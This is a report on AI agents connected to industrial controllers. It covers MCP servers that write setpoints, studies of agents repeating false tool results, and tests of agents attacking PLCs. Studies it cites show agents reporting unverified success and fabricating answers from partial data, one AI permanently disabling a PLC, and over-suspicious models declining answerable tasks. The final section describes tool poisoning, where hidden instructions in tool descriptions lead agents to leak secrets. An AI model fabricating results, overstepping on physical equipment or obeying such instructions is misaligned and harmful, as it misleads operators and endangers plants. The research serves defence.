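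A third use is understanding the process. According to the agencies, the attackers in the 2026 campaign were reading data from PLCs to learn about the plants before attempting anything disruptive. Recognisable library blocks would help at this stage, but the agencies do not report that the attackers identified any. The closest real precedent Krotofil could offer in 2021 for this kind of block-by-block survey was Havex, which suggests she knew of no attack that had used the technique itself.

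Cost has been another reason to prefer simple methods, and three laboratory tests in 2026 examined how far AI might reduce it. The largest, *PLCBench* by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gave agents based on five language models network access to four commercial PLCs that controlled simulated processes. The agents achieved and sustained the harmful condition they had been assigned in 75 of 240 runs (31%). In another 62 runs, they changed a value that the process used but could not achieve a lasting effect. No operators were present to respond, and a simulation can't show damage to equipment. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested agents that first had to reach the control network from a compromised outer system. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they did so in just over 16 minutes and met every objective in eight scenarios.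 *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that they moved a robot arm within minutes. The lab was isolated, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do at a working plant with people defending it. Forescout had an AI model adapt an existing attack from one WAGO PLC to a similar one, which took a final session of eight and a half hours, about $536 in fees and a great deal of expert help. Forescout concluded that a skilled person might have done the job faster and more cheaply, although newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. When the researchers asked the AI to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the PLC. Forescout considers this kind of accident, in which an authorised agent takes a wrong action on physical equipment, a more immediate risk than an agent that decides on its own to attack a controller.

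## How are AI agents being connected to industrial controllers?

By late 2026, anyone could download an MCP server that connects an AI agent to industrial controllers. Some of these servers can change equipment settings, such as a pump's speed, some can only read data, and several can do either, depending on a line in a settings file. Many come from individual developers or are still test versions.

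### Servers that can change a running process

WinCC OA is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects data from many controllers and gives operators the screens from which they run a plant. Its maker, the Siemens subsidiary ETM professional control, publishes an MCP server for it. According to the project's page, *WinCC OA MCP Server*, users can ask an AI assistant which pumps are running or tell it to "Set the setpoint for pump P-101 to 50%". The page warns that changes "directly affect your SCADA system and connected industrial processes" and advises testing in a safe environment first.

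Siemens promotes the same server as a way to connect factory data to cloud language models, and lists "controlled execution of operational commands" among its uses. Much of that control depends on a settings file, where an engineer lists the tools the server may offer. In version 1.2.0, the minimal setup on the project page included the tool that writes values. The sample settings file that ETM professional control supplied with version 1.3.1 still enabled it.

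Newer text on the WinCC OA project page describes a read-only setup as the default and a "safe starting point". But the sample file contains both a read-only line and an active line that enables writing, so the result depends on which line the software applies. A separate example, also headed read-only, includes a tool for managing OPC UA connections, although the page's instructions for preventing writes are to leave this tool out. An engineer who copied this example could therefore believe that the agent can't make changes when, according to the page, it can.

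Besides changing pump speeds, the write tools can stop parts of the SCADA system, delete alarm settings and change alarm thresholds. An agent with all of these tools could therefore prevent an alarm from sounding by mistake, much as an attacker could by changing a delay in a library block.

Other servers work through OPC UA. The OPC Foundation, which publishes the standard, released previews of one in August and September 2026. Its *OPC UA MCP Server* sorts tools into profiles. The default profile, "full", includes tools for writing values and calling methods, so a user who wants fewer tools has to choose a smaller profile. OPC Foundation's *Updates to Online Reference for Humans and AI* (2026) describes a separate server, also run by the foundation, that only searches its specifications and returns links to them.

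Individual developers have published others. *OPC UA MCP Server*, by kukapay, offers two tools, one to read a variable and one to write it. *OPC-UA MCP Server*, by mwieczorkiewicz, offers 18 and has more safeguards on writing. It rejects values of the wrong type, and if the equipment drops the connection, it reconnects and retries reads but not writes, to avoid carrying out a command twice. Its read-only mode, encryption and login to the equipment are all off by default.

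Following the quick-start guide for mwieczorkiewicz's server opens a public internet address so that a cloud assistant can reach the server. In the guide, this gives access only to a test server. Doing the same with a real plant could recreate the kind of exposure that attackers were exploiting in August 2026.

The warning about WinCC OA is in documentation for people, which would not normally be in the model's input. inSCADA, another SCADA vendor, warns in the write tool's description that the tool sends commands to real equipment, and also labels the tool as destructive with an MCP annotation.

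### Servers with narrower powers

Other suppliers allow only reading by default. Outside developers have written several MCP servers for Ignition, Inductive Automation's SCADA platform. One of them, listed with 43 tools in Socket's *ignition-mcp*, is read-only until the user explicitly allows writing. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* also leaves live writes off by default.

Inductive Automation (2025) announced an official module that September. According to the company's *MCP Module Early Access*, the test version contains no tools, so users have to script their own. Each tool's safeguards depend entirely on the person who wrote the script. One early user who shared some tools on the company's forum advised against using them in production and wanted far more testing before using them for anything important. Inductive Automation plans to release the full module in February 2027 with some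 ready-made tools.

Proxus, which sells a data platform for factories, goes further and argues that AI should not directly control machines at all. Its *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Manufacturing?* describes an MCP server with tools for reading and a single tool for creating or updating records. A separate built-in assistant shows each proposed change, with the old and new values, and waits for the user to approve it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the design is sensible because the user approves a specific change rather than a general intention.

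The *wago-plc-mcp-server* package on PyPI, a server for WAGO's PLCs, has a firmer limit. Its 13 documented tools use the controllers' management interface, which covers such things as firmware, network settings and the clock, but gives no access to the control program or to process values. An agent that misunderstood its instructions could not use this server to set P-101 to 50%, and changing a line in a settings file would not alter that.

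The agent could still do damage. The server can reboot a PLC, start a firmware update or switch on remote login, and one instruction can apply to many controllers at once (the developer demonstrated this with 16). Rebooting the PLC that fills the water tank interrupts its control of the pump, even though the server has no tool for controlling the pump directly.

According to the documentation, the assistant will ask for confirmation before it writes anything. The security features listed for the server include access keys, request limits and a tamper-evident log of every write, but no approval step, so the confirmation appears to depend on the model or on the application around it. An engineer could use the log to find out afterwards what the agent had changed.

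### The path of "set pump P-101 to 50%"

Suppose an operator types this instruction at a plant where an agent reaches the PLC through OPC UA. (With WinCC OA, the SCADA system would add another layer between the agent and the PLC.) The instruction goes first to the model. An AI company trained the model, and the same company or another one wrote the application around it.

The model has to work out which variable belongs to P-101. It might use a list written by the plant's engineers or search the variable names on the PLC. It also has to convert "50%" into the units that variable uses. If the PLC stores speed as a percentage, the right value is 50, but if it stores speed in hertz and full speed is 50 Hz, writing 50 runs the pump at full speed. The operator is therefore trusting both the model's interpretation and the list or names it used.

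The model then calls the write tool. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows the source code of a community wrapper with the same basic read and write tools as kukapay's. This wrapper reads the variable's current value to find its data type, converts the model's 50 to that type and writes it. The code sets no upper or lower limit and has no approval step. A plant that uses it trusts an outside developer to have written the conversion correctly and the model or the PLC to stop a bad value.

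Next, the number reaches an OPC UA server, which often runs on the PLC itself and normally comes from the PLC's vendor. The server checks whether this connection may write to this variable and whether the value has the right type, but not whether 50% is a sensible value. The plant's engineers decided which variables other software could write to, perhaps years earlier and with only the operators' screens in mind. Connecting an agent means trusting that those permissions also suit it.

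The PLC's program reads the new value on its next scan. The plant's engineers or a contractor wrote that program, partly from the vendor's library blocks. A correctly working program might reduce the speed to a permitted maximum, or ignore the value because someone has switched the pump to manual or an interlock is holding the pump off. It might also overwrite the 50 a few milliseconds later with a value from another part of the program.

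If the program accepts the 50, the PLC sends a command to the drive, the electronics that control the motor's speed. The drive, which may come from yet another manufacturer, applies its own limits before changing the motor's speed.

By that time, the wrapper may already have replied. It returns a message that it "successfully wrote" the value whenever the write call raises no error, and it doesn't read the variable again. The model turns this message into a reply for the operator, and "wrote 50 to the variable" can easily become "P-101 is now running at 50%". If the pump is in manual, this is a silent failure, in which a component reports success although the intended effect did not occur. No code has malfunctioned, because the wrapper reported the write accurately and the PLC correctly left the pump alone.

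Reading the variable again would show only whether the 50 was still there, not whether the pump had slowed down.

Another of the wrapper's tools, which writes several variables in one call, can mislead in the opposite direction. If the third write fails, the code returns an error about the third variable without mentioning the two it has already changed. An agent could reasonably conclude that the whole call had failed, and might then repeat it or give up, leaving the plant half adjusted.

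### How often models misread the request

In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) connected five language models to a Siemens S7-1500 controller through OPC UA and gave each model 50 commands, such as raising a motor's speed by 30. The commands involved between one and four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields.

The models had one tool for reading, one for writing a value and one for adjusting a value by an amount or a percentage. The adjusting tool did the arithmetic for the models. The researchers counted a command as correct only if every variable ended up as it should.

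The three commercial models, all versions of GPT-5, got 96% to 98% of the commands right. The two models with downloadable weights each got 90%. Across the five models, 15 of 250 attempts failed. In one of these, the model asked the user to confirm what was meant, which the scoring rules counted as an error, though many plant managers would prefer it. Each of the other 14 left at least one variable with the wrong value.

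Most of the errors came from a missing minus sign. For example, the largest GPT-5 model increased the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. The tool did the arithmetic correctly, but the model had given it the wrong number. In another case, a model interpreted an instruction to "drop" the speed by 5 as setting it to 5.

In three cases, a model carried out an action twice, and the researchers think it misread the tool's first reply. One of these repeats raised a speed by 40 instead of 20. When a model wrote the same text twice, the second write changed nothing. This is a good reason to prefer instructions like "set the pump to 50%" over "increase the pump by 20%" where a plant has the choice.

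The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. The test was easy in some respects, with only four variables and commands that a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. But they added no approval step or safety limits, though they note that a plant could.

Hofmann and colleagues then moved the system to a working machine in which a robot sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. An operator could say "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", and a small model on a local computer would change the speed and start the robot. The operator then heard that the system had increased the speed and started the process. The model composed this answer from the results of its tool calls as the robot was starting, so it described what the model had requested rather than what the robot had finished. The model could also read status and failure messages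 from a variable on the PLC. The researchers give no error rate for this machine.

Researchers have prototyped more ambitious arrangements. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) describes agents that plan and control whole production tasks through a digital twin, a software representation of the equipment that stays synchronized with it. Xia reports a high rate of correct commands but concludes that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

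### Whether an agent can go around MCP

The controls engineer Tobey Strauch writes in Control Design that agents cannot bypass the MCP layer to communicate directly with machine hardware, so plant engineers can keep their interlocks, checks on incoming values and network separation.

The claim is true in the narrow sense that a model can act only through other software, but that software doesn't have to use MCP. In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, the researchers connected the tools directly to the two models with downloadable weights, which reached the same PLC without an MCP server. An agent with a command line and a network path to the PLC could also write its own script, much as the attackers in the 2026 campaign had AI write theirs.

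The network's design keeps an agent on one route to the PLC. A plant can let only the wrapper's computer contact the PLC and give the agent no access to that computer except through the wrapper. Strauch's claim is then roughly right, and the plant has a single place to limit values, ask for approval and record what happened. MCP does not do any of this. Even in this position, the wrapper on Glama would let through any number of the right type.

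Strauch's better argument relies on the PLC's own checks, which work however a value reached the PLC, as long as the agent cannot change the PLC's program. But engineers have to write these checks, and a simple range check would accept a value of 50% sent to the wrong pump.

The article also suggests that plants can keep their air gaps, meaning that no network connects their equipment to the outside world. But if a cloud model's instruction can reach a PLC, there is no air gap, however many layers of software it passes through.

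### Assistants that draft code

Many engineers use AI without connecting it to a running process. For instance, NuGet's *TiaMcpServer* lets an agent inspect a project open in TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens PLCs. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) describes AI taking over repetitive work when a plant replaces an old control system, while engineers remain responsible for checking the results.

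Helping to develop projects seems to be the most common use of agents, at least among early adopters. In an Inductive Automation survey of people who downloaded its test module, about 80% used agents this way, for example to write scripts and build operator screens. Data analysis and real-time troubleshooting came next. About three quarters of the respondents were controls or automation engineers, but they were keen enough to install unfinished software, so they may not resemble engineers in general.

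An engineer has time to catch mistakes in drafted code by reading it and trying it in a simulation before loading it into a PLC, whereas a new pump speed can take effect within milliseconds. But an operator can correct a wrong pump speed with the next instruction, while a coding mistake that gets through review may stay in the program for years. A drafting assistant could also insert a vendor's block and leave an important input at its default, producing code that works but has the weakness the Lancaster researchers found.

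One server can also support both uses. The 43 tools in the Ignition package include some that write live values and others that install operator screens. The WinCC OA server can both build dashboards and change setpoints. An engineer who connects an assistant to help with screens may therefore also let it control the plant, unless someone has removed the tools it doesn't need.

### How many plants allow agents to write

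No published survey appears to count the plants that let an agent change values on running equipment. Broader surveys suggest that the number is still small.

Parsec, which sells manufacturing software, surveyed 1,200 people in 2026 and found that AI adoption remained limited in real-time operational control. According to Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 48% of manufacturers were still only piloting AI, compared with 34% of companies across all industries. The consulting firm also found that 62% were focusing AI on their operations and that 7% had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. "AI" in these surveys also includes many systems that are not agents, such as those that inspect products for defects.

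People in the industry expect agents to do much more than this. In a study reported by Industrial Equipment News, 74% of respondents expected agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions by 2028, though a "production decision" could be anything from reordering parts to changing a pump's speed.

The available download counts are small. The three previews of the OPC Foundation's server had 165 downloads in total on the package site NuGet in early September 2026, and Socket shows 184 a week for the Ignition package with 43 tools. These counts don't measure how many plants use the software, because a developer may download a package many times to test it on a simulator, and a whole factory may need only one download. A plant can also write its own wrapper, as Hofmann and colleagues did, without appearing in these counts.

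## Do agents check what their tools tell them?

Agents often don't check the results their tools return. When researchers planted false tool results in experiments in 2026, agents frequently passed them on as fact, sometimes after their own reasoning had produced the right answer. Agents did better in a simulated factory, where an inspection station and a live record of every plate's position gave them other evidence about whether an action had worked.

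For a plant, the main worry is a silent failure, such as the wrapper reporting that it "successfully wrote" a new speed for pump P-101 while the pump was in manual mode. An error message would at least have given the agent a reason to investigate.

### What a silent failure looks like to an agent

A tool that only reads data can also fail silently, by returning a normal-looking answer to a different question than the agent asked.

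*SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial data service. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. When the researchers wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service required, the search returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size range. The service had dropped the condition it couldn't parse and returned its usual success code.

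For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 answered at least one without warning. One returned count was 691 times too large. If a plant's alarm database worked this way, an agent that asked about one tank could receive the alarms for every tank.

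An agent can also pass a silent failure on to its user. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents working with computer-aided design software reported the task done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 of the attempts (14%) were silent failures. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error and may repeat it.

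### How often agents repeat a false result

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and measured how often 14 models used the false content in their final answers.

The first tool was a web search, which agents used to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The second tool was a language model that summarised documents, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The third tool ran code that the agent wrote to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed the signs.

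| Tool | Correct without the tool | Used the false result | Used it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the most informative because it covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. On other questions, an agent may not know the answer and so has good reason to rely on a search. All 14 models knew, for example, that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After seeing false search results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit.

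Agents repeated absurd results less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents still repeated it in 12.6% of cases. In the arithmetic test, they repeated 56% of false results with the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign. An agent is therefore more likely to miss a slightly wrong tank level than a negative one.

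Four more advanced models did somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the false answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where they saw it. When they had known the right answer, they abandoned it 33% to 40% of the time. Small differences between the models mean little because each model attempted each question only once with the false results. The researchers didn't give these four models the other two tools.

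Larger models in the study usually used fewer false results, though not with every tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite among much smaller models, whose agreement with a specialised prediction tool rose from 60% to 98% as they grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Choosing a larger model therefore may not prevent an agent from relying on false results.

Errors also carry over from one tool to the next. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% if both tools gave false results. An agent that reads a tank's level and calculates a pump speed from it depends on its tools in the same way. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), persistently misleading feedback could leave an agent worse off than getting no evidence about the task from its tools.

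Yang and colleagues planted these errors themselves, so the percentages measure how agents respond to a false result, not how often tools produce one. An agent would receive the same text from a faulty tool as from one that somebody had tampered with.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Many of the agents had signs that something was wrong. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when it returned false results. Rerunning a calculation didn't help, because the researchers applied the same factor to a problem's output each time. An agent could still have exposed the fault by asking the tool to add 2 and 2.

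Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, supply their full reasoning along with their answers. When they answered with the false code result, their reasoning contained some conflict, including doubts about rounding or formatting, 88% of the time for one model and 96% for the other. It contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time, respectively.

Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results warned users. Two thirds of those warnings came from a single model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate is 1.5%.

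The prompt told agents to use the code tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of this behaviour. When Yang and colleagues presented the false numbers to six of the models as something the user had said, the models repeated 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when they came from the tool, so the models were evidently able to reject them. But the models also had no tool to call in the user version, so the comparison doesn't prove that they trust tools more than people.

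Dip and colleagues also found that agents could notice a problem without correcting it. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met certain conditions, using software that silently mishandled part of the request. Seven models with downloadable weights gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. A warning that the count had failed a check sharply lowered the agents' stated confidence, but reduced the rate of wrong counts only to 70.1%.

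Warning the agents and allowing them to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%. Many agents had apparently given a doubtful number because they thought the task required one. Even with permission, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

Newer models were just as easy to mislead, but sometimes responded better to the warning. Without the warning, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of runs. The warning alone cut the error rate of the worst version, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 89% to 11%. It made little difference to one of the other versions and none to the third.

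### Half the data and a confident answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared silent tool failures with obvious ones. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and set one tool to fail in each of 2,100 runs. Some failures produced a clear error, such as a refused permission or a locked database. In others, the tool returned only part of the data, with no sign that anything was missing. The researchers designed every task with another route to the right answer.

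The agents found the right answer in 45.6% of the runs. In 37.1%, they reported that they couldn't get the data or gave no result, and in 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The paper calls these last cases fabrications, even when the agent correctly added up incomplete data. For example, one agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows.

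The type of failure affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. With partial data, agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system refused them permission, they did so in 15.3% and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1%. To check that the returned data caused the difference, the researchers varied only what the tool returned at a fixed point in each task. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

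Kaynar and colleagues use the term silent ingestion for the underlying behaviour, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data. The agent needed to try the other route, but the reply contained no sign that it should.

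An agent's success rate alone can mislead a buyer. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly about equally often, in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs, but DeepSeek fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%. A plant could cope with an agent that admits it can't read a tank's level, since an operator can go and look.

Reasoning before acting gave some protection. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. They also had a stronger model monitor the agent, while ordinary code checked whether the figures in the agent's answer appeared in the tools' output. This supervision cut fabrication to 10.8% overall, but it was still 32.1% with partial data. The supervising model was activated only by a visible error, so it never intervened in most of the partial-data runs. The code couldn't help much either, because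 an answer calculated from half of the rows matches what the tool returned.

These figures may understate the effect of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where the researchers triggered it, for instance when the tool's output was a single row that couldn't be cut. On the other hand, two of the four agents used Llama 3.1 models, which were already old by the time of the study.

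### When the checker reads the same words

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) shows how having a second model check the first one's answer can fail if both models depend on the same text.

The study used a research assistant for a historical archive. In one case, a user wanted to know how many documents dated from 1920. The archive held 4,772, but the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The search worked as designed. The fault was in the code that turned its result into words, which didn't mention the limit.

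Jeffries wrote a fuller version of each output and gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 40 questions five times with each wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. The main results come from 32 of the questions, because Jeffries had used the other eight to refine the grading:

| What the original wording left out | Answers with unsupported claims, original wording | Answers with unsupported claims, fuller wording |
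|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results existed in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a value was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| What an identification number referred to | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries then wrote a false answer to each question and asked the same three models whether the tool's output supported it. For the first three kinds of omission, the models accepted the false answers all 90 times when the output had its original wording and rejected them all 90 times when it had the fuller wording, with nothing else changed.

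With the original wording, the checkers had no way of knowing what was missing. Jeffries also tested checkers on 46 false answers that agents had written. They accepted these answers 96% of the time when asked whether the output supported them, and 98% of the time when asked whether they were correct. Supplying the missing facts but asking only about support reduced acceptance to 61%. The checkers rejected all the false answers only when they had the facts and were asked about correctness.

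Fuller wording did little to prevent mix-ups between identification numbers. Documents and scanned pages had separate numbering systems, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. When users asked for a scan number that the output didn't contain, agents gave the document number instead, even when a label identified it as a document number. Checkers accepted the false answers 18 times out of 30 with the original wording and 14 with the fuller wording. A similar mix-up between two valid addresses in a plant could send a command to the wrong pump without causing an error.

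Jeffries designed the test to be hard, choosing cases from faults already known in one system and giving each agent a single output with no chance to investigate further. The fuller wording sometimes included instructions for handling the new facts, such as not to report a word as absent when part of a document remained unsearched. Some of the improvement may come from these instructions.

### What an instruction to verify can do

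Plants could tell agents to check their tools. Yang and colleagues tested this by instructing six models to seek independent evidence whenever a tool's result conflicted with what the model knew or with the task. The models' use of false results fell from 75.4% to 70.0% with web search, from 39.0% to 35.2% with summaries and from 40.2% to 30.4% with code. The instruction did almost no harm when the tools were working properly.

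The larger drop with code makes sense because an agent that doubted a calculation could work it out another way. Searching again couldn't find the right answer, because the researchers had excluded every result that still contained it, and asking for another summary of the same document produced identical text. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the instruction would help an agent that had a reliable second source.

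The benefit was also uneven. With the instruction, GPT-5.4 nano's use of false code results fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but one Qwen model's use of false summaries rose.

Telling agents instead to compare results with their existing knowledge had a greater effect on search and summaries, but it also made the agents less accurate when those tools were right. This instruction would be of limited use in a plant, because a model's existing knowledge may include the fact that a tank can't hold a negative amount of water, but not how full the tank is today.

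Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly on faults that produced an explicit error. With partial data, the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial data as complete has no reason to report anything missing.

Instructions can also make an agent too suspicious to be useful. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run a consistency check themselves, wrong answers almost disappeared. But on tasks with no fault, the share of correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly declined to answer.

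### A simulated factory with tools that reported false success

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, tested agents in a simulated small factory. A six-sided conveyor carried plates between stations that placed wooden blocks on them, inspected the result, and delivered or recycled it. The agents operated this equipment by calling OPC UA methods through MCP tools.

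The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent had all the tools. In another, a central agent ran the conveyor and gave orders to a separate agent at each station. In the third, the station agents passed work to each other without a central agent. The researchers tested each arrangement ten times on each of nine tasks. All three completed the six ordinary tasks in at least 90% of runs.

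Two of the harder tasks involved silent failures. In the first, an assembly station reported inserting blocks but placed none, and the agents had to switch to another station. In the second, a section of the conveyor reported moving a plate that had not moved, and the agents had to send the plate round the other way.

| Silent failure | Central agent in charge | Station agents as equals | Single agent |
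|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly station places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Conveyor does not move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |

The researchers attribute the central agent's success with the conveyor to its narrower job of handling only routes and coordination. The single agent had to handle everything at once and often got stuck retrying, while the station agents each saw only part of the problem. But in another task, where every block at one station was defective, the central agent succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 90% and 100% for the other arrangements. In the failed runs, it kept sending work between assembly and inspection until time ran out.

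These explanations are plausible, but ten runs is a small sample. An arrangement with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all ten runs about one time in nine, so the gap between 70% and 100% could be chance. The gap between 40% and 100% is less likely to be chance.

Before each decision, the software gave the agents an up-to-date description of the factory, including the position of each plate. Köhle and colleagues also tested the single agent without this description. Its success rate fell from 40% to 20% with the faulty conveyor, from 100% to 90% with the faulty assembly station, and from 93% to 88% across all nine tasks. The researchers call the description critical for reliable diagnosis, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an overall difference of about five runs in 90.

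The software also showed an agent only the tools that could physically work at that moment. The inspection tool, for instance, appeared only once a plate was inside the inspection station. This filter spares the model from remembering the order of steps. It could also reveal a silent failure, because if the conveyor hadn't moved a plate, the tool for loading it at the next station wouldn't appear. The single agent may therefore have had some indirect information about the factory even without the written description.

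A filter of this kind blocks physically impossible actions but still allows unwise ones. It would allow P-101 to be set to 50% whenever the pump is ready, even if the tank is about to overflow.

### Why the factory agents did better

The most important difference between the studies seems to be whether the agent had a second source of evidence. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, every route led to the same false answer. In the factory, an agent could compare the assembly station's report with the inspection result, and the conveyor's report with the plate's recorded position.

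Dip and colleagues tested the effect of evidence more directly. They had one model judge whether each count was trustworthy, and blocked the counts it rejected. In some runs, the judge also saw the results of extra queries that tested whether the counts added up, just as the numbers of pumps running and not running should add up to the total. The share of final answers that were wrong was 70.8% without these results and 6.1% with them. Most of the remaining runs ended without a number, so the evidence prevented wrong answers but did not supply right ones. The extra queries also went to the same faulty software, so they would miss any error that kept the totals consistent.

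However, extra evidence wasn't enough to prevent wrong answers. When the judge saw the extra results but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of answers were still wrong. Similarly, in the arithmetic test, most models could solve the problems on their own but still gave the tool's false number about a third of the time.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar weakness across 17 models. They tested the models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should stop and say why. The models did worst when the reason to stop was a conflict between two pieces of evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that a register listed as 2025. On average, they handled both tasks in such a pair correctly only 28% of the time. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason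 in a tool's result.

The factory agents had a stronger reason to deal with a conflict, because they couldn't finish the order otherwise. If a plate hadn't moved, the next station had nothing to work on. An agent answering a question, by contrast, can finish just as easily with a false number as with a true one. The factory agents' instructions also made inspection a normal step, so they didn't have to decide for themselves to check the assembly station.

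An agent that sets P-101 to 50% is in a similar position to the agent answering a question. Once the wrapper reports that it wrote the value, the task looks complete, and no later step depends on the pump slowing down. The factory results therefore offer little reassurance about a plant where the agent has a simple write tool and no separate reading of the flow.

The scoring also favours the factory agents. Yang and colleagues counted each false result that reached an answer. Köhle and colleagues counted a run as a success if the product was eventually delivered, so a factory agent could accept a false report many times and still succeed.

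Of the four main studies, only the factory study involves industrial equipment, and that equipment was simulated. The study used one model, Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, in a compressed form that runs on a single workstation. More capable models might find the faults sooner. Real equipment would make the job harder, because the description of the factory came from the simulation, which always had the correct position of each plate. In a real plant, that information would have to come from sensors, which can also be wrong.

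Retries were also harmless in the simulation, but on a real production line each extra tool call might move a machine. The faulty conveyor task required at least 21 calls, and successful runs took between 26 and 88.

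## Can an agent's tool library itself be turned against it?

Yes. In July 2026, two researchers planted hostile instructions in tools, mostly in their descriptions, and agents followed them in 22.9% of runs. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the most resistant model to almost 50% for the least. Attackers have also published real tool packages that copied people's emails or stole their login details.

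A false result from a tool can lead an agent to a wrong answer. Someone who controls a tool's text or code can also try to give the agent a different task, such as sending a private file to a stranger. The malicious text or code may be in the tool from the start, arrive in a later update, or come from outside in text that an uncompromised tool passes on.

### Instructions in a tool's description

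Tool poisoning means tampering with a tool's description or code to mislead an agent that uses it. The model receives the description as ordinary text, like the user's request, and MCP doesn't reliably mark the description as information and the request as an order. If whoever wrote the description hid an instruction in it, the model may carry out that instruction as part of its job.

This exploits trust in behaviour, since the model has only the description to go on.

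A poisoned tool can cause harm even if it can do little itself, because its description can also affect how the agent uses tools from other servers. An engineer who reviews each server separately may therefore miss the danger of connecting one whose tools all seem harmless.

### How often agents follow poisoned tools

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models with 45 poisoning scenarios. They ran each model in 11 frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and once without a framework, making 9,720 combinations.

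In each run, the agent had a harmless task and two MCP servers. One was legitimate and offered tools for handling files and making web requests, while the other supplied the poisoned text. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server that stood in for the attacker's and recorded whatever it received.

Of the 9,215 runs that gave a result, 2,113 counted as successful attacks under a broad definition. The secret reached the web server in only 255 runs, or about 3% of the 9,215. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. Most of the remaining successes were calls that included the attacker's address but went to a dummy tool, which recorded the call and sent nothing. The danger is therefore probably greater than the 255 confirmed leaks suggest, though data would have escaped in fewer than 2,113 runs.

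The choice of model made the biggest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

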